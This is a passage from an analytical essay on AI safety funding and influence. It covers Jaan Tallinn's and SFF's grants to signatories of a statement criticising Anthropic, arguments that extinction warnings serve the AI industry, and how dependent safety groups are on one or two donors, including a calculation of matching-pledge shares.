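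The charge about the safety policy is solid, because anyone can compare the two versions. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement isn't a technical test of Anthropic's models. A company can weaken its promises and still have the safest models on the market, though customers then have to rely on its judgment.

Several signatories run groups that FLI or Tallinn pays for or helps to govern. The names come from The National and from Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to all of them:

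- Max Tegmark, the chair of FLI
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm
- Nate Soares, the president of MIRI
- Tristan Harris, the president of the Center for Humane Technology
- the leaders of ControlAI, which reportedly has Tallinn's support

In 2025 SFF recommended a total of $3.1 million of Tallinn's money for the groups of Hendrycks, Soares and Harris, who later warned investors about his most valuable holding. Tegmark urged people to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Tallinn also appears to sit on the board of the charity that published the text, though the evidence is thin. News reports don't name him as a signatory, but they name only a fraction of the 80.

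This is strong evidence against the idea that Tallinn's grants buy silence about Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the signatories had no interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Hendrycks has worked as a safety adviser to xAI. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI development to go faster and is unlikely to want Anthropic to pause. Others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, have no obvious stake. Investors don't seem to have cared, as early indications on the day put Anthropic's opening value at around $2 trillion.

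Hendrycks claimed that some groups feared for their future funding. That funding would probably come more from Anthropic and its staff than from Tallinn. Besides the founders' pledges, about half of the company's employees have promised shares to charity under a company matching scheme. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. At the price of the share sale, 5% is worth $75 billion, more than 2,000 times SFF's 2025 round. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations, but a group that does both research and advocacy might still hope for a grant.

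The claim is plausible but hard to check, because a group that kept quiet for this reason wouldn't say so. A list of who declined to sign wouldn't prove it, since some people in AI safety sincerely think Anthropic is better than the alternatives. The best test will be whether groups that receive Anthropic money later become less critical of the company than similar groups that don't receive any.

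At least one SFF grantee criticised Anthropic before the statement. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of reasons to doubt the company, including its changed safety policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who cited actions that had cost the company money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese firms and supporting California's transparency law. Calvin was also one of the first to share Coxon's post, which *Follow the Power* treats as a sign that Anthropic's early investors backed the protest. An organisation under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely both to criticise the company and to share the post.

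### Does talk of extinction help the AI industry?

Some critics on the left think warnings about extinction help AI companies rather than threaten them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares these companies with the tobacco industry. He argues that cigarette makers defended themselves by asking for more research into present harms, while AI companies direct attention to enormous future ones. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made. His example is FLI's 2023 letter, in which Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed.

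The argument works better for the companies than for FLI. FLI wrote the letter, takes no money from AI companies, and pressed the EU to extend the AI Act to general-purpose models, which many companies opposed. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the signatories planned a diversion, and he thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Companies do seem to have found the warnings useful once others had made them popular. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later.

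Anthropic and OpenAI had more to gain in September 2026, when they were preparing to sell shares. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the debate had again moved to existential risk and away from dangers such as AI in weapons that already kill people. Anthropic responded that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most advanced models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly complains that Anthropic has focused on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to ordinary errors.

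Mowshowitz has a good reply to the claim that warnings about extinction are marketing. AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about the risk, and the most worried ones keep resigning so they can speak. A company that wanted the publicity would encourage its employees to talk. But this doesn't fully answer Shoker, since a company can dislike uncontrolled warnings from its staff and still find its chief executive's warnings helpful.

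Sacks thinks the warnings hurt the industry, and Kayser-Bril thinks they help it. Both can be partly right, because rules that hurt AI companies in general may help the one with the best reputation for safety. Tallinn would benefit from such rules as a shareholder in that company. He would lose heavily from a ban, which is a reason to take his support for pause campaigns more seriously than his support for modest safety rules.

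### Living on one or two donors

Donors choose groups that already agree with them, so they rarely need to tell a group what to say. Other groups learn what gets funded. Each group can be sincere while the field as a whole reflects its donors' opinions. Disclosure rules don't help much with this, because there is no improper instruction to disclose.

Dependence also makes groups fragile. Redwood Research, which tests methods for controlling AI systems, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to itbb, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The revenue figures exaggerate the danger a little, since American charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. But Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 with almost no income, and a smaller group would have had to close.

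The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, failed to get it, and used up his own savings between six-month grant cycles. He said the field had "effectively one big funder". An applicant in that position has good reason to propose whatever the funder seems to want. The AI Futures Project names SFF as a main source of its money, and PauseAI probably gets most of its income from SFF's two donors for now.

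METR shows that a group can broaden its funding and still be dependent. itbb reports that METR deliberately moved away from the dominant donors, though it has since accepted Tallinn's money. METR still needs AI companies to let it test unreleased models, and they can refuse at any time.

SFF's Matching Pledges, which pay out only as a group raises money elsewhere, are meant to make this better. If Tallinn adds *m* dollars for each outside dollar, his share of the combined money is

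*m* / (1 + *m*).

When Tallinn matches other donations at a rate of 1x, he supplies half of the combined money, and at 0.25x he supplies a fifth. If every group with a pledge in 2025 had raised enough to collect all of it, his share of the combined money would have been 36%. If he then stopped giving, a group with that share and no other income would lose about a third of its budget instead of nearly all of it.

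The effect of matching depends on who the other donors are. A group that meets its target with one cheque from Coefficient Giving has gone from one donor to two, both of them early investors in Anthropic. Matching is also hardest for the groups that most need it, because they have no fundraisers and few supporters. In 2026 only about a quarter of Tallinn's money in the Main Round came as Matching Pledges. PauseAI's grant wasn't among them, so its terms give PauseAI no incentive to find other donors.
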